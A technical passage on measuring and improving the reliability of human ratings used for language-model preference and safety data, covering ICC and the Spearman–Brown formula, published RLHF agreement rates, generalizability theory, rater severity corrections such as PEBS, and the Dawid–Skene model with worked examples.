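
Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score for similarity of meaning. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets was 0.574 with one rating per pair from each set and 0.940 with the average of all 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rater value. The predictions were also accurate when they estimated the single-rater ICC from only two ratings per pair, so a small pilot with two ratings per item can help a developer choose a panel size.

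Many papers publish averaged ratings but report only the single-rater coefficient, which understates how reliable the published data are. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for example, 468 people judged 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha between one rater and the average of the others was 0.320, which is lower than the reliability of the averaged ratings.

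Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rater and the panel's average, because the panel's reliability can be high even when the rating process is poor. A single-rater ICC of 0.1 suggests that the instructions are vague or the items barely differ, yet averaging 81 raters would still give a reliability of 0.9. Better instructions might achieve the same result with far fewer raters.

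The formula applies to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, which supply the final label in many preference and safety datasets. A developer who uses majority votes can have two separate panels rate a sample of items and compute kappa between the two panels' majority labels. Resampling the existing ratings is cheaper, but it works best with about 20 or more ratings per item.

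### The reliability of preference scores for text and speech

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how the reliability of preference ratings grows with the number of raters. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models, with two answers to each prompt. They drew a quarter of the prompts from those whose answers differed most in length, to ensure some variety. One group of raters read the answers and another heard a computer voice speak them.

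Researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical answer in an attention check. That left 94 raters, 48 for text and 46 for audio. Each rater scored both answers to each of 20 prompts, using a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the numbers.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings per answer | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Single-rater ICC (95% interval) | 0.241 (0.170–0.299) | 0.312 (0.229–0.378) |
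| Panel ICC (95% interval) | 0.738 (0.646–0.792) | 0.806 (0.732–0.848) |
| Krippendorff's alpha for scores | 0.228 | 0.315 |

The audio ratings look somewhat more reliable, but the small difference could be due to chance. Broukhim and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 good, so a single rater's reliability is poor in either format. Panels for preference data usually have three to five raters. For text ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.49 with three raters and 0.61 with five.

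Rearranging the formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires $K = 4(1 - \rho)/\rho$ raters. This is 12.6 for text and 8.8 for audio, so a developer would need about 13 text raters or 9 audio raters. These estimates are rough. Across the 95% intervals for the single-rater ICC, the number needed ranges from 10 to 20 for text and from 7 to 14 for audio.

The number of raters needed also depends on the items. Broukhim and colleagues used ratings from the same study to recompute the text ICC on two subsets of 30 prompts and got 0.147 and 0.085. At 0.085, a panel would need 44 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. A developer who plans to rate difficult or closely matched answers can't rely on an ICC from a more varied set.

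ICC can be low because raters barely vary their scores, not only because they disagree. In a follow-up experiment, 22 people heard the earlier conversation read aloud in a single voice before rating the answers, and the single-rater ICC was 0.032. Ten of them barely moved the slider between answers, so their scores hardly separated good answers from bad ones. The researchers could not tell whether the single voice had bored people or the sample was unlucky.

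How a researcher codes the ratings can also make a coefficient misleading. Alpha was close to zero in both groups for raters' direct choices between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. But the study varied which answer came first, so two raters who preferred the same answer could record opposite choices.

These ICCs describe scores for individual answers, but a reward model learns from choices between two answers to the same prompt, which may be less reliable. If people score every answer to one prompt highly and every answer to another poorly, the ICC rises even if they disagree about which answer to each prompt is better. In the text group, a single rating favoured the same answer as the full panel on only 61% of prompts. When the researchers randomly split the text panel in half on one of the 30-prompt subsets, the halves favoured the same answer on only 54% of prompts.

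### Published agreement rates for preference data

The best-known agreement figures for preference data are raw percentages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters on about 63% of comparisons. That figure comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample of the data.

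OpenAI's figures are higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports only 60% agreement among its own researchers, but they were choosing among four texts instead of two.

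Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by language models. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their raw agreement was 71.4%, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss's kappa was 0.428, with a 95% interval of 0.412 to 0.444.

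The table below adjusts these percentages for the number of options, assuming that raters who guessed would pick each option equally often.

| Task | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Chance | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four texts (2019) | Researchers with each other | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Four summaries (2019) | Researchers with hired raters | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Two summaries (2020) | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
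| Answers to instructions (2022) | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Dialogue replies (2022) | Researchers with raters | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Research reports (2026) | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 50% | 0.43 |

After this adjustment, the 60% agreement on the four-way task is at least as good as the 72% on the two-way tasks. The Anthropic figure remains low, but it measures agreement between raters and researchers. Raters may apply a different standard from the researchers and still agree well with each other.

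Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but judgments made after a discussion are not independent. Lv and colleagues deliberately included difficult pairs in the expert dataset by keeping only the two best reports for each question. The experts' 71.4% agreement is therefore not evidence that they judge less consistently than OpenAI's raters.

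Agreement can vary by subject even within one dataset. In the expert data, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to some topics being easier to verify and others more subjective. They call their overall result "moderate", following a widely used scale, but such labels hide the differences between subjects. For alpha, Elangovan and colleagues report that researchers conventionally treat values below 0.67 as unreliable, yet studies of computer-generated text average 0.62. They advise interpreting a coefficient in light of the task instead of applying one cut-off everywhere.

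Single-rater agreement is also a poor guide to how well a model can perform. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels, and their best model reached 65.7%. But they tested the model against the majority vote of three experts, which is more predictable than one expert's choice. If 70% of experts prefer report A in every pair, two randomly chosen experts agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches the majority of three 78% of the time. Lv and colleagues' best model may therefore have more room to improve than the gap between 65.7% and 71.4% suggests.

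Combining votes had a similar benefit in OpenAI's summarization data, where taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

None of these coefficients measures whether raters judged the right thing. An error that all raters share can raise the ICC, because it makes some items score consistently higher than others. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer answers received higher scores, especially in text. If length is not part of quality, some of the measured reliability comes from a shared bias.

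Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The company had told them to reward honest answers but did not expect them to check many facts. Elangovan and colleagues note more generally that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read. They recommend breaking an answer into separate facts for raters to check, so that good writing influences the result less.

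Raters may also apply a different definition from the one the developer intended. The researchers who built *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, disagreed with their raters about what made an answer harmless, including how far an incorrect answer should count as harmful. Revising the criteria raised agreement between the two groups by about 15%. Comparing the raters only with each other might not have revealed the problem.

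Two panels can reach opposite conclusions for good reason. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, the text and audio panels favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Much of this disagreement could be noise, given how often halves of the text panel disagreed with each other, but a statistical test showed that the format did change preferences on particular prompts. One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes. Readers preferred an answer with three facts, scoring it 82 against 48 for an answer with one. Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer answer had strayed from the request. The right panel for a developer to follow depends on whether people will read or hear the product's answers.

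## Separating variation due to items, raters and occasions

The ICC combines every source of disagreement between ratings of the same item into a single error term. A designer who sees a low ICC therefore can't tell whether to hire more raters, train the existing ones or ask them again on another day. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error by source. It comes from educational testing and is still used there. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses it to compare human and AI examiners on 120 essays by students of Chinese.

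### The parts of a rating

In the invented pilot below, three people score the same four conversations for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 100.

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 35 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

The theory treats the score that rater $r$ gives to item $i$ as a sum:

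$$x_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + c_{ir} + e_{ir}.$$

The overall average is $\mu$, and the item effect $a_i$ is how much more harmful the conversation is than average. The rater effect $b_r$ is severity, a person's tendency to score everything high or low. The rater-by-item effect $c_{ir}$ is that person's lasting view of that conversation, beyond their general severity. Occasion noise, $e_{ir}$, is whatever would change if they scored it again, such as a lapse of attention. With only one score in each cell, $c_{ir}$ and $e_{ir}$ cannot be estimated separately, and their sum is the residual. For example, rater 3's score of 80 for conversation 2 is the sum of the overall average (50), the item effect (0), the rater's severity (15) and the residual (15).

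The variance of each part is called a variance component. In the pilot, the squared residuals add up to 1,800, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual variance of 300. The three rater averages have a variance of 225. Each averages over four residuals, which contribute 300/4 = 75 of that variance, leaving 150 for rater severity. The four conversation averages have a variance of 600, of which the residuals contribute 300/3 = 100, leaving 500 for items.

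Safety raters can differ in severity about as much as conversations differ in harm. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of this kind to about 101,000 ratings, in which 252 people judged 1,340 conversations as safe, unsure or unsafe. Converted from the published odds ratios, the standard deviations are 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for raters. The fitted values imply that a rater of average severity calls a typical conversation unsafe about 17% of the time, compared with 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient.

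### From a pilot to other panel sizes

A designer uses the theory in two steps. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives their usual names: a G-study estimates the variance components from a pilot, and a D-study uses them to project the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. For the projection, the designer divides each error component by the number of ratings that will average it out. With the pilot's numbers, the reliability of a conversation's average score from K raters is

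$$\frac{500}{500 + 300/K} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{500}{500 + (150 + 300)/K}.$$

The version without the 150 suits a designer who only wants to rank conversations that were all judged by the same people, since a strict rater raises every score equally. It gives 0.63 for one rater and 0.83 for three. The version with the 150 suits scores that will be compared with a fixed cut-off. It gives 0.53 for one rater and 0.77 for three.

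The pilot can also show that raters add little error. In *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (Talbot, 2017), three trained raters scored 60 teachers' written answers to five classroom scenarios. On a scale for flexible teaching, differences in rater severity accounted for only 2% of the variance, while almost 60% came from teachers doing well on some scenarios and badly on others. Doubling the scenarios to ten would raise reliability from 0.54 to about 0.71, and two raters would then give nearly the same reliability as three. The raters had clarified the scoring guide themselves during training, which may be one reason they differed so little.

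A pilot with three raters, like the invented one, is too small for actual planning. In Kishore's simulated example, the estimated variance in severity among three language-model raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding items does little to narrow this interval, because each rater still supplies only one severity. The pilot can have some missing ratings, however. Analysts usually estimate the components with a mixed-effects model, as Broukhim and colleagues did for their ICCs, and Kishore found that deleting 3% of the ratings at random barely changed the estimates.

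### The error in an average score

A safety test often reports one number for a whole model, such as the average harm score over all conversations. Suppose K raters each score all N items, and both are random samples from larger populations. The average then contains the average of N item effects, whose variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}/N$. It also contains the average of K severities. Each rater's severity appears in N of the ratings, but it is the same number every time, so repeating it cancels nothing and the variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}/K$. The NK residuals are all separate draws. Because the parts are independent, their variances add:

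$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}.$$

The table applies this formula to the pilot's components. The standard error is the square root of the three terms' sum.

| Items (N) | Raters (K) | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 7.5 |
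| 1,000 | 3 | 0.50 | 50.00 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 50.00 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 30 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely improves the result, because it still includes the three raters' average severity. Using ten times as many raters more than halves the error. Having too few items can likewise limit the benefit of adding raters. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when every participant responds to the same sample of stimuli, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit set by the stimuli.

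Analysts usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item averages by $\sqrt{N}$. This omits the rater term, because rater severity shifts all the item averages together. In the example with three raters and 1,000 items, it gives a standard error of 0.8 when the true one is 7.1. A 95% interval built from it would contain the population's average only about 17% of the time, compared with 48% for 100 items, because the extra items greatly reduce the calculated standard error but only slightly reduce the true one.

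In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same problem with language models as raters. Three models judged 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including those specific to particular items and instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

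The rater term belongs in the error only when the results are meant to apply beyond the panel that produced them. A company that wants to know what the public thinks, or whether another panel would pass the same model, has to include it. If the company only wants to know what its own permanent panel thinks, that panel's severity is part of what it is measuring.

K in the rater term is the number of different people whose severity enters the average. If 60 people share the work equally and three of them rate each of 1,000 conversations, the rater term falls from 50 to 150/60 = 2.5 and the standard error falls from 7.1 to 1.8, with the same 3,000 ratings. But different conversations now have different raters, so differences in severity add noise to any comparison between conversations.

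### Severity in comparisons and in absolute scores

Suppose the developer in the pilot counts a conversation as unsafe if it scores above 60. Rater 1 would then flag one of the four conversations, rater 2 would flag two and rater 3 would flag three. Yet all three agree that conversation 4 is more harmful than conversation 1. When one person compares two items, their severity appears in both scores and the subtraction removes it:

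$$x_{1r} - x_{2r} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1r} - c_{2r}) + (e_{1r} - e_{2r}).$$

Severity therefore doesn't affect preference pairs, as long as it shifts both answers' scores equally. A rater who stretches or compresses the scale also picks the same answer, although they may call it "much better" where someone else would say "slightly better". Raters' personal views still affect the comparison. For example, rater 2 considers conversation 3 worse than conversation 2, and rater 3 thinks the opposite.

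For absolute judgments, examiners often estimate severity and correct for it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* *(2026)* describes the many-facet Rasch model, which puts the difficulty of an exam question and the severity of the rater on a single scale of log-odds. Adapted to a yes-or-no safety question, it becomes

$$\log \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \text{harm of the item} + \text{severity of the rater}.$$

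One extra point of rater severity on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance of an "unsafe" label to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%, so severity matters most on borderline items. A rater's severity can also drift over time, so a correction made only at the start of a long project may be outdated by the end. Developers can check for drift by having raters label some of the same items again at intervals.

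When a panel compares several systems, a rater's general severity cancels out, but a preference for one system's style does not. Anand (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using language models as judges. The error from judges favouring different systems doesn't shrink as items are added, so it limits how reliably one judge can rank systems. When judges scored answers to prompts from the MT-Bench benchmark from 0 to 5, the limit on reliability was 0.60 for a set of nine judges and 0.80 for the six most current ones. When judges instead chose between each system's answer and a fixed competitor's, the limit rose to 0.99.

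Subtraction does not guarantee that improvement, because it does not remove a judge's taste for one system. Anand's comparison test also covered only 11 systems and four model judges, and people may differ in taste more than those models did. Comparison introduced an order bias as well. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

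### Lasting views and momentary slips

The pilot cannot show why rater 1 gave conversation 3 only 20 when the other two gave it 65. Rater 1 may find that kind of conversation harmless, or may have skimmed it. Each rater scored each conversation only once, so any split of the residual variance of 300 between raters' lasting views and noise would fit the data equally well.

Asking the same raters to score the same items again separates their lasting views from occasion noise, as it does for choices between answers. If a rater's lasting view doesn't change and the noise is independent between occasions, the two scores differ only because of noise, and their average squared difference is twice the noise variance. With a residual variance of 300, an average squared difference of 200 would mean that occasion noise has a variance of 100 and lasting views account for the other 200. Repeats are therefore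 a poor way to gain precision. Averaging two scores from the same person would cut the residual variance only to 250, while averaging scores from two people would cut it to 150 and also halve the severity variance.

The few retests of preference ratings suggest that slips are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is no better than the 72 to 77% agreement between different people in OpenAI's data. However, the tasks differ, and 75 comparisons leave a margin of at least ten points either way. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better", because the "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent.

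*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports larger swings in PRISM, where some participants happened to rate identical exchanges more than once. One person scored the same neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The researchers picked out inconsistent cases, so these examples don't show how often such swings occur. They also note that widely used preference datasets rarely contain such repeats.

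Without repeat ratings, a study can partly separate lasting taste from noise in the residual by checking whether a person's other ratings predict it, since they cannot predict independent slips. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, fitted models that learn a person's taste from 20 of their ratings and predict the rest. The models' predictions had a higher correlation with actual ratings than predictions from the population alone, by 0.033 for the attractiveness of faces and 0.092 for artworks. For the pleasantness of odours, the gain was at most 0.006 and could have been chance. The artwork result is evidence of lasting taste. The odour result is harder to interpret, because a person may have a lasting opinion about one smell that is unrelated to their other opinions, and only a retest could distinguish that from noise.

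### Estimating each rater's use of the scale from few ratings

Correcting for severity requires an estimate for each rater, and many raters contribute only a handful of ratings. PEBS, Raj's correction for how people use a rating scale, handles this with partial pooling, a compromise between treating everyone alike and trusting each person's own data completely. It first fits a straight line for each rater:

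$$\text{rater's score} = \alpha_r \times \text{reward model's score} + \beta_r + \text{error}.$$

Here $\beta_r$ is the rater's baseline, and the slope $\alpha_r$ is how much they stretch the scale. PEBS then pulls each person's estimates towards the average, a step called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. In PRISM, where scores run from 0 to 100, Raj estimated a $\tau^2$ of 115.7 for baselines and a residual standard deviation of 23.5, so $V$ is about $23.5^2/n$ for someone with $n$ ratings. If six ratings put a person's baseline 20 points above average, the weight is 0.56 and PEBS uses 11 points. With 50 ratings the weight is 0.91 and it uses 18.

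The table shows how much shrinkage contributes to the 8.6% cut in prediction error on PRISM.

| Conversion from reward model to rater | Typical error in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Adjusting only the raters' baselines achieved a 7.46% reduction, so most of the full 8.58% reduction came from correcting for severity and little from correcting for how people stretch the scale. The full reduction fell to 5.88% when the test held back whole conversations, which suggests that part of it may reflect something specific to a conversation instead of a rater's lasting habit. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so a high baseline could mean that a rater was generous or that their prompts got better answers than the reward model's scores indicated.

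That ambiguity is less of a concern in PluriHarms, whose 15,000 harm ratings are enough for each of its 100 raters to have judged all 150 prompts. PEBS reduced the error on this dataset by 9.66%.

On PRISM pairs, the reward model picked the answer that the rater preferred 68.34% of the time, whether PEBS gave each rater a separate line or all raters shared one. The figures match because any line with a positive slope keeps the two answers in the same order. If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, a rater with a slope of 8 and a baseline of 50 gets predictions of 66 and 58, and one with a slope of 3 and a baseline of 70 gets 76 and 73. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was too slight to change the result. PEBS is therefore useful for predicting absolute scores, such as harm ratings, but cannot improve a choice between two answers.

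Raters' habits had to be measured directly because their backgrounds barely predicted them. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the baselines and slopes. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and baseline remained significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to predict better than a single line fitted to everyone, and with about three it does worse. Fitting each person a separate line without shrinkage takes about 20 ratings per person to beat the single line. Even in the full PRISM data, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. People with unusual rating habits and few ratings are most at risk of this, because the method pulls them hardest towards an average that doesn't fit them. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority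 raters wherever extreme views matter.

The method also failed badly with some reward models, in a test that did not use individual people as raters. HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five quality scores (such as coherence and verbosity) as if they were five raters. With reward models trained only on the coherence scores, PEBS cut the error in predicting coherence by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium-14B, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to every answer, which may be why PEBS failed with them, though Raj did not establish the cause. On individual people's ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models Raj tried, including one built on a smaller Llama model.

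## Inferring each rater's errors from the ratings: the Dawid–Skene model

Correcting for severity suits scores from 0 to 100, because a rater's habits shift or stretch the scale. With labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", a rater can have different error rates on safe and unsafe items. One rater may miss a third of the unsafe conversations but never flag a safe one, while another flags nearly everything. An analyst could count each rater's mistakes by checking the ratings against the correct labels, but developers usually use a panel because they don't have those labels.

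*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from the ratings alone. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records, which contain many errors and often can't be checked against the patient's true answer.

### The model and its likelihood

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one correct label, which nobody observes. The prevalence $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose correct label is $k$. Each rater $r$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta^{(r)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the rater answers $l$ when the correct label is $k$. For safety votes, the matrix reduces to two numbers, the share of unsafe conversations that the rater flags and the share of safe conversations that they flag.

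The model also assumes that raters err independently once the correct label is fixed. If rater 1 misses an unsafe conversation, rater 2 is no more likely to miss it than any other unsafe conversation. For each possible label, the probability of the votes on an item is therefore a product over raters. Averaging over the labels and multiplying over the N items gives the likelihood, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) set out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*:

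$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{r} \theta^{(r)}_{k,x_{ir}}.$$

Here $x_{ir}$ is the label that rater $r$ gave item $i$. The inner product includes only the raters who judged the item, so not every rater has to label every item. Fitting the model means finding the prevalences and matrices that maximize the likelihood.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

The error rates would be easy to find from the correct labels, and the labels would be easy to find from the error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to find the probability $q_{ik}$ that the correct label of item $i$ is $k$:

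$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_r \theta^{(r)}_{k,x_{ir}}}{\sum_{m} \pi_m \prod_r \theta^{(r)}_{m,x_{ir}}}.$$

The maximisation step counts each rater's answers as if the labels were known, except that an item with a 70% chance of being unsafe counts as 0.7 of an unsafe item and 0.3 of a safe one:

$$\theta^{(r)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_{ir}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik}.$$

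The sums for a rater's matrix cover only the items that the rater judged.

The table below shows the six conversations we used earlier to compare agreement coefficients, with 1 meaning "unsafe". The starting guess for each conversation is the share of raters who voted "unsafe".

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Starting guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
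| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The round begins with the maximisation step. The starting guesses add up to three unsafe conversations out of six, so the prevalence is 0.5. Rater 2 flagged conversations 1, 2 and 3, which count as 1 + 1 + 0.667 = 2.667 unsafe conversations out of 3, or 0.889. The same three flags include 0.333 of a safe conversation out of 3, or 0.111. The same calculation for the others gives:

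| | Flags an unsafe conversation | Flags a safe conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Rater 2 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Rater 3 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

The expectation step then revises the labels. Raters 1 and 2 flagged conversation 3 and rater 3 did not. With a prevalence of 0.5, the joint probability that the conversation is unsafe and receives these ratings is 0.5 × 1 × 0.889 × 0.333 = 0.148. The joint probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.5 × 0.333 × 0.111 × 1 = 0.0185. The probability that it is unsafe, given the ratings, is therefore 0.148/(0.148 + 0.0185) = 0.889. This is high for a two-to-one vote, partly because rater 3 misses an estimated third of unsafe conversations.

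Each further round cuts the remaining uncertainty to a third of its previous value. The algorithm's probabilities that conversation 3 is unsafe and that conversation 4 is safe both converge to 1. It estimates that rater 2 makes no errors, rater 1 flags a third of safe conversations, and rater 3 misses a third of unsafe ones.

Six conversations are too few to justify such certainty. Suppose only rater 3 flags a seventh conversation. According to the fitted matrices, rater 1 never misses an unsafe conversation and rater 3 never flags a safe one, so the model gives these ratings zero probability under either label. Pullin and colleagues report that EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own paper. To prevent this, they add a prior, which acts like extra ratings from each rater. By default, it adds eight ratings of safe conversations and eight of unsafe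 ones, with 60% of each set correct. If the inferred labels are taken as known, rater 3's estimated rate of flagging safe conversations rises from 0 to 3.2/11, or 29%. The prior suggested in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, would give 11%. With 300 safe conversations instead of three, both estimates would be about 1% or less.

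Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to maximise the likelihood. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but according to the 2024 review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, so the starting guess matters.

### What the model needs in order to work

Two raters are too few to determine the model's unknowns. Their yes-or-no votes form four patterns, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater). Three raters produce eight patterns, which supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody understood in 1979 under what conditions the data determine the unknowns.

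*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* sets out three conditions, from later proofs, for inferring raters' errors. First, at least three raters must label enough of the same items. Second, each rater's answers must depend on the correct label (formally, the rater's confusion matrix must be non-singular), so someone who flips a coin does not count towards the three. Third, the analyst must assume that raters are mostly right, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout the solution gives another with the same likelihood, in which rater 2 is always wrong. Under further conditions, items shared by only two raters are enough if the panel is large.

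Meeting these conditions doesn't help much if each rater labels few items. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts $(RL + 1)(L - 1)$ free parameters in the model for $R$ raters and $L$ possible labels. A six-point preference scale therefore needs 30 parameters per rater, but in a panel like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, the average rater gives only 20 to 30 ratings. Safety data poses a further problem because one label is rare. If 3% of conversations are unsafe and a rater judges 100, the estimate of how often they catch unsafe ones rests on about three conversations.

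Shared errors do more damage because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose safe and unsafe conversations are equally common, raters A and B always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, and rater C works independently and is right 90% of the time. The model can fit the votes perfectly by taking A's answers as the correct labels, so it estimates that A and B are 100% accurate. C agrees with them when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of items, so the model estimates C's accuracy at 66%. Adding more items makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. The same pattern can arise without copying when raters' shared training leads them to the same mistakes.

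Items of unequal difficulty also break the independence assumption, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. Suppose three raters are always right on half the items and right 60% of the time, independently, on the other half. Each is 80% accurate overall, but the model reproduces their votes exactly by giving each an accuracy of 86%. It then assigns a unanimous vote a 99.6% probability of being right, when the true figure is 95% overall and only 77% on the hard items.

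### Simpler and richer versions

Many extensions respond to the shortage of ratings by restricting the confusion matrix or by sharing information between raters.

| Version | What it changes | Free numbers per rater with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 6 |
| Class-conditional | A rater's mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong labels | 3 |
| One-coin | A rater has the same accuracy whatever the correct label | 1 |
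| Spammer–hammer | A rater is either always right or answers at random | A choice between two types |
| Homogeneous | All raters share one matrix | None (6 for the whole panel) |
| Hierarchical | The fit pulls each rater's matrix towards the panel's average | 6, partly shared |

The simplest versions work poorly on safety data. If 3% of conversations are unsafe, someone who calls everything safe is right 97% of the time, and a one-coin model would treat them as an excellent rater. The original model would estimate that they give the same answer whatever the correct label, so their votes would cancel out of the expectation step. It therefore already handles spammers if it has enough ratings from each.

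The hierarchical version, which uses partial pooling as PEBS does, is a better compromise. Pullin and colleagues cite simulations and examples in which it generally predicted better than the original model.

Other extensions add a difficulty term for each item, so that a difficult item raises every rater's chance of error. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) add two more terms, for how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easily a rater could guess the answer. They argue that without such terms the Dawid–Skene model does not reproduce the patterns in real ratings, and that this mismatch biases anything trained on its labels. But estimating the extra terms requires more ratings per item, and it is less clear when the data determine them.

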